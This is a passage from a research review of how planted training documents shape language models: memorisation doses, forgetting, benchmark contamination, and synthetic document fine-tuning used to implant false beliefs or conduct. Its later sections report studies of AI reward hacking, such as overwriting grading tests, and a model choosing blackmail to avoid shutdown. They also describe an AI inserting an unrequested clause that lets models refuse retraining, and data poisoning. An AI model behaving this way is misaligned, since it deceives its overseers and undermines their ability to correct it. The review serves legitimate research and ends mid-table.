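Suppose, as a simplification, that each gain fades independently along the line fitted for exact repetition, which reaches zero after about 25,000 steps. If a text returns at regular intervals, the total gain eventually levels off, because each new gain only replaces what the older ones have lost. The table shows the total gain that would remain just before each new exposure.

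| Steps between exposures | Total remaining, in multiples of one gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 25,000 or more | 0 |

The last row begins at the learnability threshold, beyond which gains from a fact do not accumulate. Chang and colleagues suggest that this threshold explains why language models learn so little about obscure subjects. They also suggest that models can state popular facts earlier in training because the gains from those facts accumulate faster.

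Chang and colleagues measured the accumulation and the early forgetting, but they extrapolated the threshold. Their measurements end about 6.3 billion tokens after the last exposure, when 31% of the gain remains according to the fitted line. The line is estimated to reach zero at 105 billion tokens, 17 times as far from the last exposure. At the same checkpoint, the estimates for other probes and for reworded passages range from 87 billion to 760 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues never planted a passage at such long intervals to see whether the model failed to learn it, and they caution that the real threshold probably differs between kinds of fact, for example because some facts have many related ones in the data.

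Real mentions are also unevenly spaced. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, one mention every 105 billion tokens comes to about 143 mentions. If 100 mentions fell at random instead, many gaps would be shorter than the threshold and some gains would overlap. So even if the line does reach zero, we should expect models' recall of facts to decline gradually as subjects get rarer, without a sharp cut-off.

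### The dose curve in the twin experiment

Banaei and colleagues planted some arXiv papers up to 32 times during mid-training to measure how the training effect grows with repetition. The last column of the table gives the share of planted papers they detected at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out partners.

| Dose | Training effect, nats per token | Effect per copy | Effect ÷ spread | Detected |
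|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 | 2.21 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 | – | – |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 | – | – |

The researchers modeled the effect as proportional to the number of copies raised to some power. The best-fitting exponent was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.04, so doubling the number of copies doubles the effect. They found no sign of diminishing returns up to 32 copies.

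We would expect this if each copy adds its own gain and each gain fades independently. But it does not test the learnability threshold, because mid-training lasted only 50 billion tokens. Even two copies at opposite ends of it would have been closer together than the 105 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues estimated for the threshold.

The averages are also less certain than the column of effects per copy makes them look, because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher doses and 40 at a dose of 32. The detection rates are even less certain, because there were so few held-out papers that one or two of them determine the 1% threshold.

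### Why steady growth can look sudden

A straight line in log-likelihood can produce an abrupt jump on a different test. Take an invented passage that starts at −2.0 nats per token and gains 0.02 with every copy, and suppose that all its tokens are equally predictable. If the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the chance that it reproduces a 32-token continuation exactly is

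chance of exact recall = e^(32 × average log-likelihood per token)

After 50 copies, the average log-likelihood is −1.0 and the chance of exact recall is about one in 80 trillion. That chance rises to 0.2% after 90 copies, 4% after 95, and 53% after 99. A researcher who tested only exact recall would see almost nothing for 90 copies and then a sudden change, although every copy had the same effect on the log-likelihood. This steady increase has to end when the log-likelihood reaches zero, its maximum. Tests that always take the most probable token behave similarly, since one wrong token is enough to fail.

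The Hubble models show the same gap between measures. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in log-likelihood at 4 copies, but exact recall began to differ only at 16. The number of copies needed to memorize a passage therefore depends on the test, and they point out that the choice of measure affects how a court might read such evidence.

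Other measures level off at high doses. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a randomly chosen planted book passage had a higher log-likelihood than a randomly chosen withheld one 54% of the time at a dose of 1 copy, 73% at 16, 99.6% at 64 and 100% at 256. The test can therefore barely distinguish 64 copies from 256, even if the model memorized the passages planted 256 times much more strongly.

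### The same doses in five times as much data

Hubble's perturbed models saw each planted item the same number of times whether they trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, covering copyright, privacy and benchmark questions, memorization rose more slowly with repetition in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it, along with removing duplicates, to reduce the risk from sensitive text.

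Forgetting is a simple explanation. On average, four randomly placed copies are 20 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 100 billion apart in the larger one, and the wait between the last copy and the end of training is also five times as long. The comparison can't separate the effects of the wider spacing, the longer final wait, and the slower fall in the learning rate over a longer run.

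Four copies of a planted MMLU question left a stronger trace than one, even though the average gap between copies, 100 billion tokens, was close to the estimated learnability threshold. On the most sensitive detection test, a planted question outscored a withheld one 58% of the time when planted once and 73% when planted four times. This is weak evidence against a strict threshold, because some of the random gaps were much shorter than average and the last of four copies usually appears later in training than a single copy.

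Wei and colleagues conclude that retention depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their experiment supports the direction of that claim, but it doesn't show that five times the data exactly cancels five times the copies. Souly and colleagues (2025), by contrast, concluded that poisoning a model takes a nearly constant number of samples, however large the corpus. Adding more data may therefore do more to keep a model from memorizing a private address than to keep it from learning a planted trigger.

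### Contaminated test questions

The dose curve matters for benchmark scores because test questions and their answers often end up in web data. In their shared training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted questions from seven benchmarks with the correct answers. They included 8,000 questions 4 times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times, and another 2,000 questions 144 times, and withheld 10,000. Compared with the withheld questions, accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on questions included 4 times and 19 points higher on those included 144 times.

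The 1-point figure is less certain than the 19-point one. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted another set of questions only early in training and measured the effect after roughly 150 billion more tokens. It was still significant at the highest dose, which is plausible, but it was also significant at the lowest dose and not at the doses in between. They suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Such a difference could easily account for 1 point in the main experiment too.

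In a smaller corpus, a single copy of a test question can be enough to raise a benchmark score. Hubble's perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on three benchmarks after one exposure: PopQA (facts about people and things), HellaSwag (the most likely continuation of a description), and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The models had learned particular answers rather than how to do the task, since they mostly did no better on withheld questions from the same benchmarks and did worse on WinoGrande.

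### Adjusting the dose during training

All but one of these experiments fix the dose in advance and measure the result. In the other, Bordt and Pawelczyk let a program adjust the dose of four fictional texts to meet a target for the probability of the correct answers, which rose linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end.

The program doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps if the measured probability was more than 5% too low, and halved it if the probability was more than 5% too high. Doubling and halving caused large swings, so the researchers later capped each change at 256 texts and then at 64.

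The probability followed the target noisily and finished at 0.05, below the target of 0.08. The model learned some of the facts, reaching a final accuracy of 25%. Over the run, the program inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each text. If a paraphrase averages 400 tokens, that is about 16,000 exposures per text.

Concentrating the paraphrases near the end of training might have produced the same accuracy with far fewer tokens. The program used many of the tokens early on to hold the probability at a low target, and the model probably forgot much of what it gained from them. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that the paraphrases came from a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and may have been less informative than natural text.

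### Correcting test scores with planted questions

Developers can correct a contaminated benchmark score if they know how the model responds to questions it has trained on. Wei and colleagues (2026) propose "spiking" the training data, which means planting some test questions at known doses and withholding others. The developer can then use the model's log-likelihoods on the planted questions to estimate the probability that it trained on any other question.

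The simplest correction gives less weight to questions that the model has probably trained on. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model has trained on 150 of them. It gets 90% of those right and 40% of the other 350, for a score of 55%. Dropping the 150 questions gives 40%, which is correct if they were a random sample of the test. But if they were hard questions, the model might have got only 10% of them right without having seen them. Its score would then have been 31%, so the 40% estimate is 9 points too high.

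A second correction therefore estimates how the model would have done on each question without contamination, using another language model's confidence as a guide to difficulty. The combined estimate is the average over all questions of

P(trained on it) × P(correct without training on it) + P(not trained on it) × observed result

where the observed result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

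Wei and colleagues checked these corrections against the standard Hubble model's score by simulating tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. In the last column, the contaminated questions were hard ones with a dose of 64 or 256.

| Correction | Dose 1 | Dose 16 | Dose 64 or 256 | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
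| Less weight on contaminated questions | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| Estimated results for every question | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 |

The combined method removes most of the error when contamination is heavy and random. At a dose of 1, it does slightly worse than no correction, but there is little error to correct. Hard questions remain a problem for every method, and an error of 10 points is too large to rank models that score close together. When the contaminated questions were easy, the uncorrected score was off by 0.5 points and the combined method by 11.2, so a developer who corrects without knowing which questions leaked can make an accurate score less accurate.

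Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the first correction, because it fits a curve with only two parameters, but the estimates of difficulty needed several hundred. Withholding ten questions as a clean test instead would be of little use, because the sampling error alone would be around 15 points.

Developers may not need to plant questions from the benchmark they want to correct. When Wei and colleagues calibrated the first correction on planted Wikipedia passages, the error on heavily contaminated MMLU tests fell from 13.1 to 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 when they calibrated it on MMLU itself. At a dose of 16, however, the Wikipedia version had an error of 6.9 points, slightly more than the 6.4 without any correction. All of these simulations used exact copies, but real contamination also includes paraphrased questions, which may be harder to detect from log-likelihood.

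## Whether the moment of exposure matters

Two planted items with the same dose can have different effects if the model trains on one early and the other late. Comparing them directly doesn't separate the effects of the learning rate at exposure, the amount of later training, and the state of the model, which may become better or worse at absorbing new information as it trains on more text. The two main experiments on timing seem to contradict each other.

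### Early text lost in Hubble but not in the twin experiment

For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. One model received the planted items only in the first half of training, another only in the second half, and the other four only in a single quarter. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorized and reproduced more of them than the ordinary perturbed model, which received them throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training.

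Comparing the quarters with each other is cleaner than comparing them with the ordinary perturbed model, because squeezing the same copies into a quarter of the run also puts them four times as close together. A text with a dose of 256 appears about every 47 steps instead of every 186. The model therefore has less time to forget between copies, which could account for part of the last-quarter model's advantage over the ordinary one.

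In the twin experiment, Banaei and colleagues spread their documents throughout mid-training and found almost no relationship between a document's position and its effect at the end. Over the first 90% of the run, planting a document 1,000 updates later raised its final training effect by 0.00036 nats per token. The final effect of a document planted at update 20,000 would therefore be only 0.0065 nats per token larger than that of one planted at update 2,000. That difference is nearly a third of the average effect of 0.0221, so the relationship is not quite flat, but the contrast in Hubble is much larger.

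### Large gains that fade and small gains that last

The 24 checkpoints show that, over 45 billion tokens, the model forgot some of what it had learned. Someone who examined only the finished model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing. The table gives the measured peak for each group, the share of that peak that remained at the end, and, in the last column, the product of the two.

| Document planted | Peak, nats per token | Share kept | Effect at the end |
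|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

Documents planted early in training had a large initial effect, most of which faded. The effect of documents planted late was small but mostly lasted, so both groups had an effect of about 0.018 at the final checkpoint. That checkpoint alone can't show how much was forgotten, because every document planted late was both more recent and planted at a lower learning rate.

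The learning rate fell linearly to zero, so on average it was about 11 times as high for the early group as for the late group, but the measured peak gains differ by a factor of only 3.9. Part of this discrepancy probably comes from the delay before the next checkpoint, during which the early documents could have lost more than half of their gain. If they did, and the late documents lost almost nothing, the true peaks would differ by a factor of about 9. The data are therefore compatible with gains roughly proportional to the learning rate, but they don't establish that relationship.

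The amount of later training differed even more. The learning rates of the remaining updates added up to about 0.74 on average after an early exposure, and to less than 0.01 after a late one.

The two influences did not cancel exactly. The average effect over the whole run was 0.0221, so documents planted between the two groups probably ended with a larger effect than either group, at around 0.024. This fits the advice in *Octen-WebGR* to show a model important examples late, but before the learning rate falls below a quarter of its peak, because the model learns little from exposures at lower rates. In the twin experiment, the rate fell below that level at about update 17,900. The advice comes from fine-tuning a search model, so the exact threshold may not apply here.

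Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation depends on their learning-rate schedule. They also note that a document's position determines which ordinary data surrounds it, and they cannot separate the effect of that data from the effect of the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, we would expect early and late documents to have about the same effect at first. Only the forgetting would then differ, so late documents should end with the larger effect.

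Bordt and Pawelczyk found this pattern in their watermark data, where later watermarks were easier to detect at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused noise. They call this recency bias. They added new watermarks every 1,000 steps and kept the learning rate high until the last 10,000 steps. The result supports the learning-rate explanation, but only indirectly, because a watermark is not a document and nobody ran the same items under both schedules.

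### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

The Hubble timing models and the twin experiment differ in several ways at once.

| | Hubble timing models | Twin experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A model trained on 4 trillion tokens |
| Length | 100 billion tokens, about 47,700 steps | 50 billion tokens, 23,852 steps |
| Dose | 1 to 256 | 1 |
| Placement | One period per model | Throughout one run |
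| Measures | Log-likelihood, choice of answer, generated text | Log-likelihood |

The shape of the learning-rate schedule is probably not the main reason. Many pretraining runs use a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the maximum rate, which makes the average rate in the first quarter of training 6.6 times the average in the last. In the twin experiment, the rate fell linearly to zero, and the ratio was 7. If Hubble used such a cosine schedule, late items were at about the same disadvantage in both experiments.

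Forgetting after an early exposure could differ much more. A model trained from scratch usually starts with a far higher learning rate than one in mid-training. Chang and colleagues list a rate of about 0.0004 for the billion-parameter OLMo model early in pretraining, whereas mid-training in the twin experiment began at about 0.000075. With a maximum of 0.0004 and the cosine curve, the learning rates over the last three quarters of a Hubble run would add up to about 6, which is eight times the sum after an early document in the twin experiment.

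Hubble's models were also much less developed when they trained on the early items, since the first quarter of training covers only 25 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues found that the billion-parameter OLMo model was still so erratic after 168 billion tokens that they could not fit a usable forgetting line for most of their probes. They suggest that a model needs some amount of training before it can stably acquire facts, and that smaller models need more.

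The number of repetitions and the choice of measure also matter. A recitation test would not detect an average effect of 0.018 nats per token, so Hubble's early items could have had a lasting effect of that size even though the model no longer reproduced them. Conversely, the twin experiment's result for single exposures doesn't show that a model would recite a document repeated 256 times early in training as readily as one repeated late.

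Heavier overwriting and an immature model seem the most likely explanations, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Until one does, the advice to put sensitive text early is best supported for repeated text in a model trained from scratch. The twin experiment gives little reason to expect that reordering documents would help much within a mid-training stage whose learning rate falls to zero.

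### Do models learn less as pretraining goes on?

To isolate the effect of the model's state, researchers can plant the same text at several checkpoints and keep the learning rate the same. Chang and colleagues planted text at three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, taken after about 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. In their main runs, the immediate gain from an exposure was no larger at later checkpoints. However, the learning rate at the last checkpoint was about a third of the rate at the first, which could have masked an improvement. They repeated the test with smaller batches and the average of the three learning rates at every checkpoint, and the gain was still no larger at later checkpoints.

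In these runs, forgetting was also no longer slower at the last checkpoint. For memorization of passages with identical wording, the decay constant even rose, from 0.29 at the first checkpoint to 0.35 at the last. The exception was composition, whose constant for reworded passages fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion: later checkpoints learn less and forget more. They attribute this to a change in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Such a layer's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

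output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The vectors v are parameters, and the input determines the weights c. Kim and colleagues average the size of each weight over many tokens and divide it by the sum of all the averages, which gives each vector a share pᵢ. The knowledge entropy of the layer is then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ)

and they add this up over all layers. If a layer had four vectors and used them equally, H would be 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one vector had a share of 97% and the others 1% each, H would be 0.17. The entropy matters for learning because the gradient for a vector is proportional to its weight. When a few vectors carry most of the weight, training keeps changing those few, and new knowledge may overwrite old.

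Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but the fall was small. For the smaller model, the plotted values all lie between about 143 and 144, a change of less than 1%.

To test the consequences, Kim and colleagues took checkpoints of the smaller model and trained each on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. They planted 130 invented passages from the collection Chang and colleagues used, 70 of them ten times with new wording and 60 once. "Learned" in the table is the percentage improvement in the log-probability of the expected endings by the end of training. "Lost" is the percentage drop in the average score on six benchmarks.

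| Pretraining steps before the test | 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, learning rate 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Learned, learning rate 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| Lost, learning rate 0.0004 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Lost, learning rate 0.0001 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

When training resumed at the higher learning rate, the last checkpoint learned a quarter less than the first. At the lower rate, it learned slightly more than the first and slightly less than the third. Much of the apparent decline therefore depends on the learning rate.

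A likely reason is that 0.0004 was close to the first checkpoint's own learning rate but a much larger jump for the last checkpoint, which had reached the end of its schedule, where the rate is lowest. This explanation also fits the result in another setting, with batches of 2,048 sequences, where the last checkpoint's log-probabilities got 92% worse. Kim and colleagues attribute that result to too short a warm-up. The jump in learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the loss of old abilities, which grew from checkpoint to checkpoint at both rates.

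The studies also measure at different times. Chang and colleagues look for the peak within 50 steps of an exposure, so their effectivity hardly includes forgetting. Kim and colleagues measure only at the end, up to 1,600 steps later. A model that gained just as much from each exposure but forgot it faster would look unchanged in the first study and worse in the second. Chang and colleagues also continued training on OLMo's own data, while Kim and colleagues used PubMed, a new domain. When Kim and colleagues used ordinary web text instead, the gap between the first and last checkpoints shrank from 6.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

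Neither study withheld comparable passages from training. This matters more with PubMed, because switching to a new domain can change predictions of every invented passage. The passages planted once had lower log-probabilities at the last checkpoint than at the start. The model may have forgotten them, or training on biomedical abstracts may have made it worse at predicting stories about fictional governments. A comparison with withheld passages would have distinguished these explanations.

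Knowledge entropy correlates strongly with learning (0.94) and forgetting (−0.96) across checkpoints, but so would almost anything that changes steadily during training. Kim and colleagues obtained better evidence by scaling up the parameters that control the least-used half of the stored vectors in the last checkpoint. The model then generally learned more and forgot less, and it did worse when they scaled those parameters down. The altered model still did not match earlier checkpoints with similar entropy, so low entropy can be only part of the cause.

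We can't infer much about Hubble's timing models from these results. Kim and colleagues think that the OLMo model stabilizes at around step 118,000, or roughly 500 billion tokens, and that its ability to acquire knowledge improves until then. Hubble's timing runs end long before that, so their models may well get better at learning as training proceeds, even if models get worse at it late in a longer run.

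### Choosing the order of useful data

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two runs from the same checkpoint, each with 50,000 steps of falling learning rate. One used natural text, and the other added 7% instruction data. Scores rose sharply in both, and the instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU. Neither run placed the same data earlier, so the comparison shows the effect of the instruction data but not whether its timing mattered.

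*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares different placements of the target data during training. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, saving the target data for the end gave worse results than spreading it evenly. When the learning rate stays on a plateau and then drops, the paper does place the data at the end, because the loss falls fastest during the drop. The schedule may matter because the learning rate is low for much longer on a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the rate is below a quarter of its maximum for the last third of training, compared with only the last 2.5% for a plateau followed by a linear drop over the last tenth.

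Commercial developers tend to change the data mix and the learning rate at the same time. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose developers raised the share of reasoning data and made the learning rate fall faster in the same stage. That doesn't show whether the combination is the best one. The paper instead fixes the amount of target data and varies its timing under different learning-rate schedules.

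Useful data sometimes helps more when it comes early in training. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), abstract data that is not natural language improved later question answering most when the model trained on it before any language. It helped less in the middle of language pretraining, and when it came after language pretraining it gave no average improvement, even at the best learning rate tested. The abstract phases had their own optimizer, and the language schedule paused during the middle ones, so a falling language learning rate does not obviously explain the difference. The early phase may have left the model better able to learn language. If so, training data can have a lasting benefit even if the model soon forgets the individual examples.

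## Planting documents in fine-tuning to change beliefs and conduct

Researchers who want to change what a model believes or how it acts usually plant documents during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, partly because it costs less. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, paid about $80 to generate the documents for each false fact and then fine-tuned an existing model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 processor-hours to pretrain each model. In this literature, a model "believes" a claim if it consistently answers and acts as though the claim were true.

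### From a proposition to a treated model

Researchers call the method synthetic document fine-tuning. An early account on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reported success with all but the most implausible beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues developed the method further. One of their false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They planted each fact in four steps:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year on Earth still be the same length?
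2. A language model proposed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for each kind. It wrote 40,000 documents that support the claim, averaging 500 tokens, and revised them once.
3. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of every planted document.
4. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to predict this text, as in pretraining, usually with one fact per model.

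The web pages and the tag are there because models trained without them tended to bring up the planted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

A strict test also needs a control model trained on documents of the same kinds and topics but without the false claim. For the cake example, these documents could give the true temperature. Otherwise, any effect of training on 40,000 documents about baking could be mistaken for an effect of the claim. *Believe It or Not* mainly compares its trained models with the original model, which had not trained on any such documents.

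Researchers also need to check what the documents say. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents meant to make a model accept retraining even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent, and consent to objectionable retraining then stayed at zero at every dose. This is only an anecdote, but if he hadn't checked the documents, Lundqvist could easily have concluded that models resist this belief.

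### How firmly do models hold a planted fact?

A model that answers "450°F" may only be reciting, so Slocum and colleagues also tested the fact indirectly. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The treated models used the false facts, except the least plausible ones, in all three kinds of task. An untreated model with a persuasive system prompt also tended to use the false facts.

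The prompted and treated models diverged when the researchers challenged them. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the treated models usually kept it. The treated models probably weren't just pretending, because an untreated model told to pretend that the claim was true did well on ordinary questions but much worse when also told to scrutinize its reasoning.

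*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise in which fine-tuning teaches a model to adopt facts stated in a special part of the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model abandoned the facts more easily when repeatedly challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts of four kinds. In a smaller model, they also tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, could distinguish planted falsehoods from true statements. The last column of the table shows the results.

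| Kind of false fact | Example | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | All |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | All |

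To train the probe, the researchers planted 20 true facts and 20 false ones in the same way. The true facts are a matched control, because a probe that detected only the style of synthetic documents would flag them too. When the researchers left out the true facts, the probe caught more of the false earlier events. Even with this control, the probe flagging a fact as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

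A model's conduct can also differ from its stated beliefs. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that relied on it.

The researchers did not choose the facts at random. For recent events, they chose surprising real news, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and planted a version in which it hadn't happened. These versions were already plausible to the untreated model. That model also refused to answer about half of the open-ended questions on these events, compared with a fifth for the treated models. The researchers scored only the answers, so the two scores may cover different questions. It would be better to prepare two equally plausible versions of each event and choose at random which to plant, as Hubble did with its paired headlines.

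### What strengthens a planted belief?

Models usually began to favour the false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible facts. But for one implausible fact, agreement with the false claim fell from 80% to 50% when models trained on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps.

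Variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers that depended on the fact indirectly. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that their auxiliary views helped more with inferences than with stated facts. Belief in the claim rose substantially when a language model revised poor documents to agree with the description of the fictional world and to state the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

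Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but hardly affected belief in the more plausible ones, although the model could recognize the documents as false when asked directly. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, believed the planted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

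Planting one fact can also shift other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model shifted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also shifted control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model's control beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs did not always change much. An experiment that tests only related questions can't distinguish a coherent change of belief from general damage to what the model knows.

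### From a description to conduct

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description seen only in training. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them, each reworded 300 times. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The test prompts contained no instructions for the task, so a model responding as Pangolin could only have learned to answer in German from its training. Larger models followed the descriptions more accurately.

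*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, early 2025) applied the idea to misconduct. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by overwriting the test that grades a program. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and another in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it and use the related vocabulary about equally often.

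The table shows results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a separate Haiku model. "Reasoning" is the share of answers in which the model's notes showed it aiming for reward.

| Measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
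| Reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The second set of documents is a valuable control. In the XL model, documents denying that Claude hacks rewards still increased reasoning about reward by 1.7 percentage points over the untreated model. Without this control, a researcher would attribute the whole 6.8-point rise after the "always" documents to their claims about Claude. The difference between the two sets is 5.1 points. Hu and colleagues think some "never" documents increased this reasoning because they discuss maximizing reward and argue that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

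The two sets changed the XL model's reward hacking in opposite directions, so the 5.6-point gap between them combines two effects. Documents that explain reward hacking but make no claim about Claude would help separate these effects. The "always" set was also larger (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million) and included three extra claims. Its size probably mattered little, because most of the change in hacking came in the first 59 million tokens, but the extra claims may have contributed to the gap.

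Some criteria for reward hacking were loose; one counted pretentious language in a description of an artwork. The most serious behaviour, trying to overwrite the grading test, was rare. The Haiku model trained on "always" documents did this in 0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% for the untreated model and 0.01% for the model trained on "never" documents. Realistic post-training brought the rate close to zero in every case, but smaller effects on flattery and milder hacking sometimes remained.

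The influence of planted documents can also survive post-training and show up only later. After Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful, none of them reasoned about reward often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train them on tasks that rewarded hacking. All the models hacked more, but those earlier trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

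### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice and colleagues asked whether text about AI has similar effects when it is part of pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI removed. For the third they added documents in which AI systems behave well, and for the fourth, documents in which AI systems behave badly. The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens in each case.

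The researchers tested the models on questions that each posed a dilemma with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions came from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and for each of these a language model had written about 2,800 documents of each type describing similar situations. It wrote none for a second group of questions, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

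| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 points on questions with matching documents and by 34 on the others. In *FictionalQA*, a similarly small gap showed that the model had learned little about the particular events. Here a small gap is the desired result, because the researchers wanted to change a general tendency, not just the answers to particular questions. But all the questions have the same two-option format and deal with similar dangers, so the model may have learned to recognize the kind of option the documents favour.

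The evidence from misaligned documents is much weaker, and hardly shows that the model came to prefer misaligned actions. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that ignored what the options said would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The documents raised the model's rate from slightly below 50% to about 50%, and had no effect on the textbook questions.

After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

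They also varied when models received the documents. Some received them only in mid-training, the last 9% of the run, and others only in an extra stage afterwards, the last 1%. These models had about a tenth as much planted text as those that received it throughout, but before post-training their behaviour changed more. After post-training, it was less clear which timing had the larger effect. Models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when aligned documents appeared throughout and 15.2% when they appeared only in the extra stage.

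The advantage of late documents resembles the result from Hubble, where models best remembered text planted in the last quarter of training. However, the advantage may partly reflect concentration, since planted documents made up half of the extra stage and only 1% of the other stages. Comparing mid-training with the whole run avoids this problem because the concentration was the same, although the amount of planted text still differed.

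### When does alignment training carry over to new situations?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether training could stop Claude from acting badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example conversations and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

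| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
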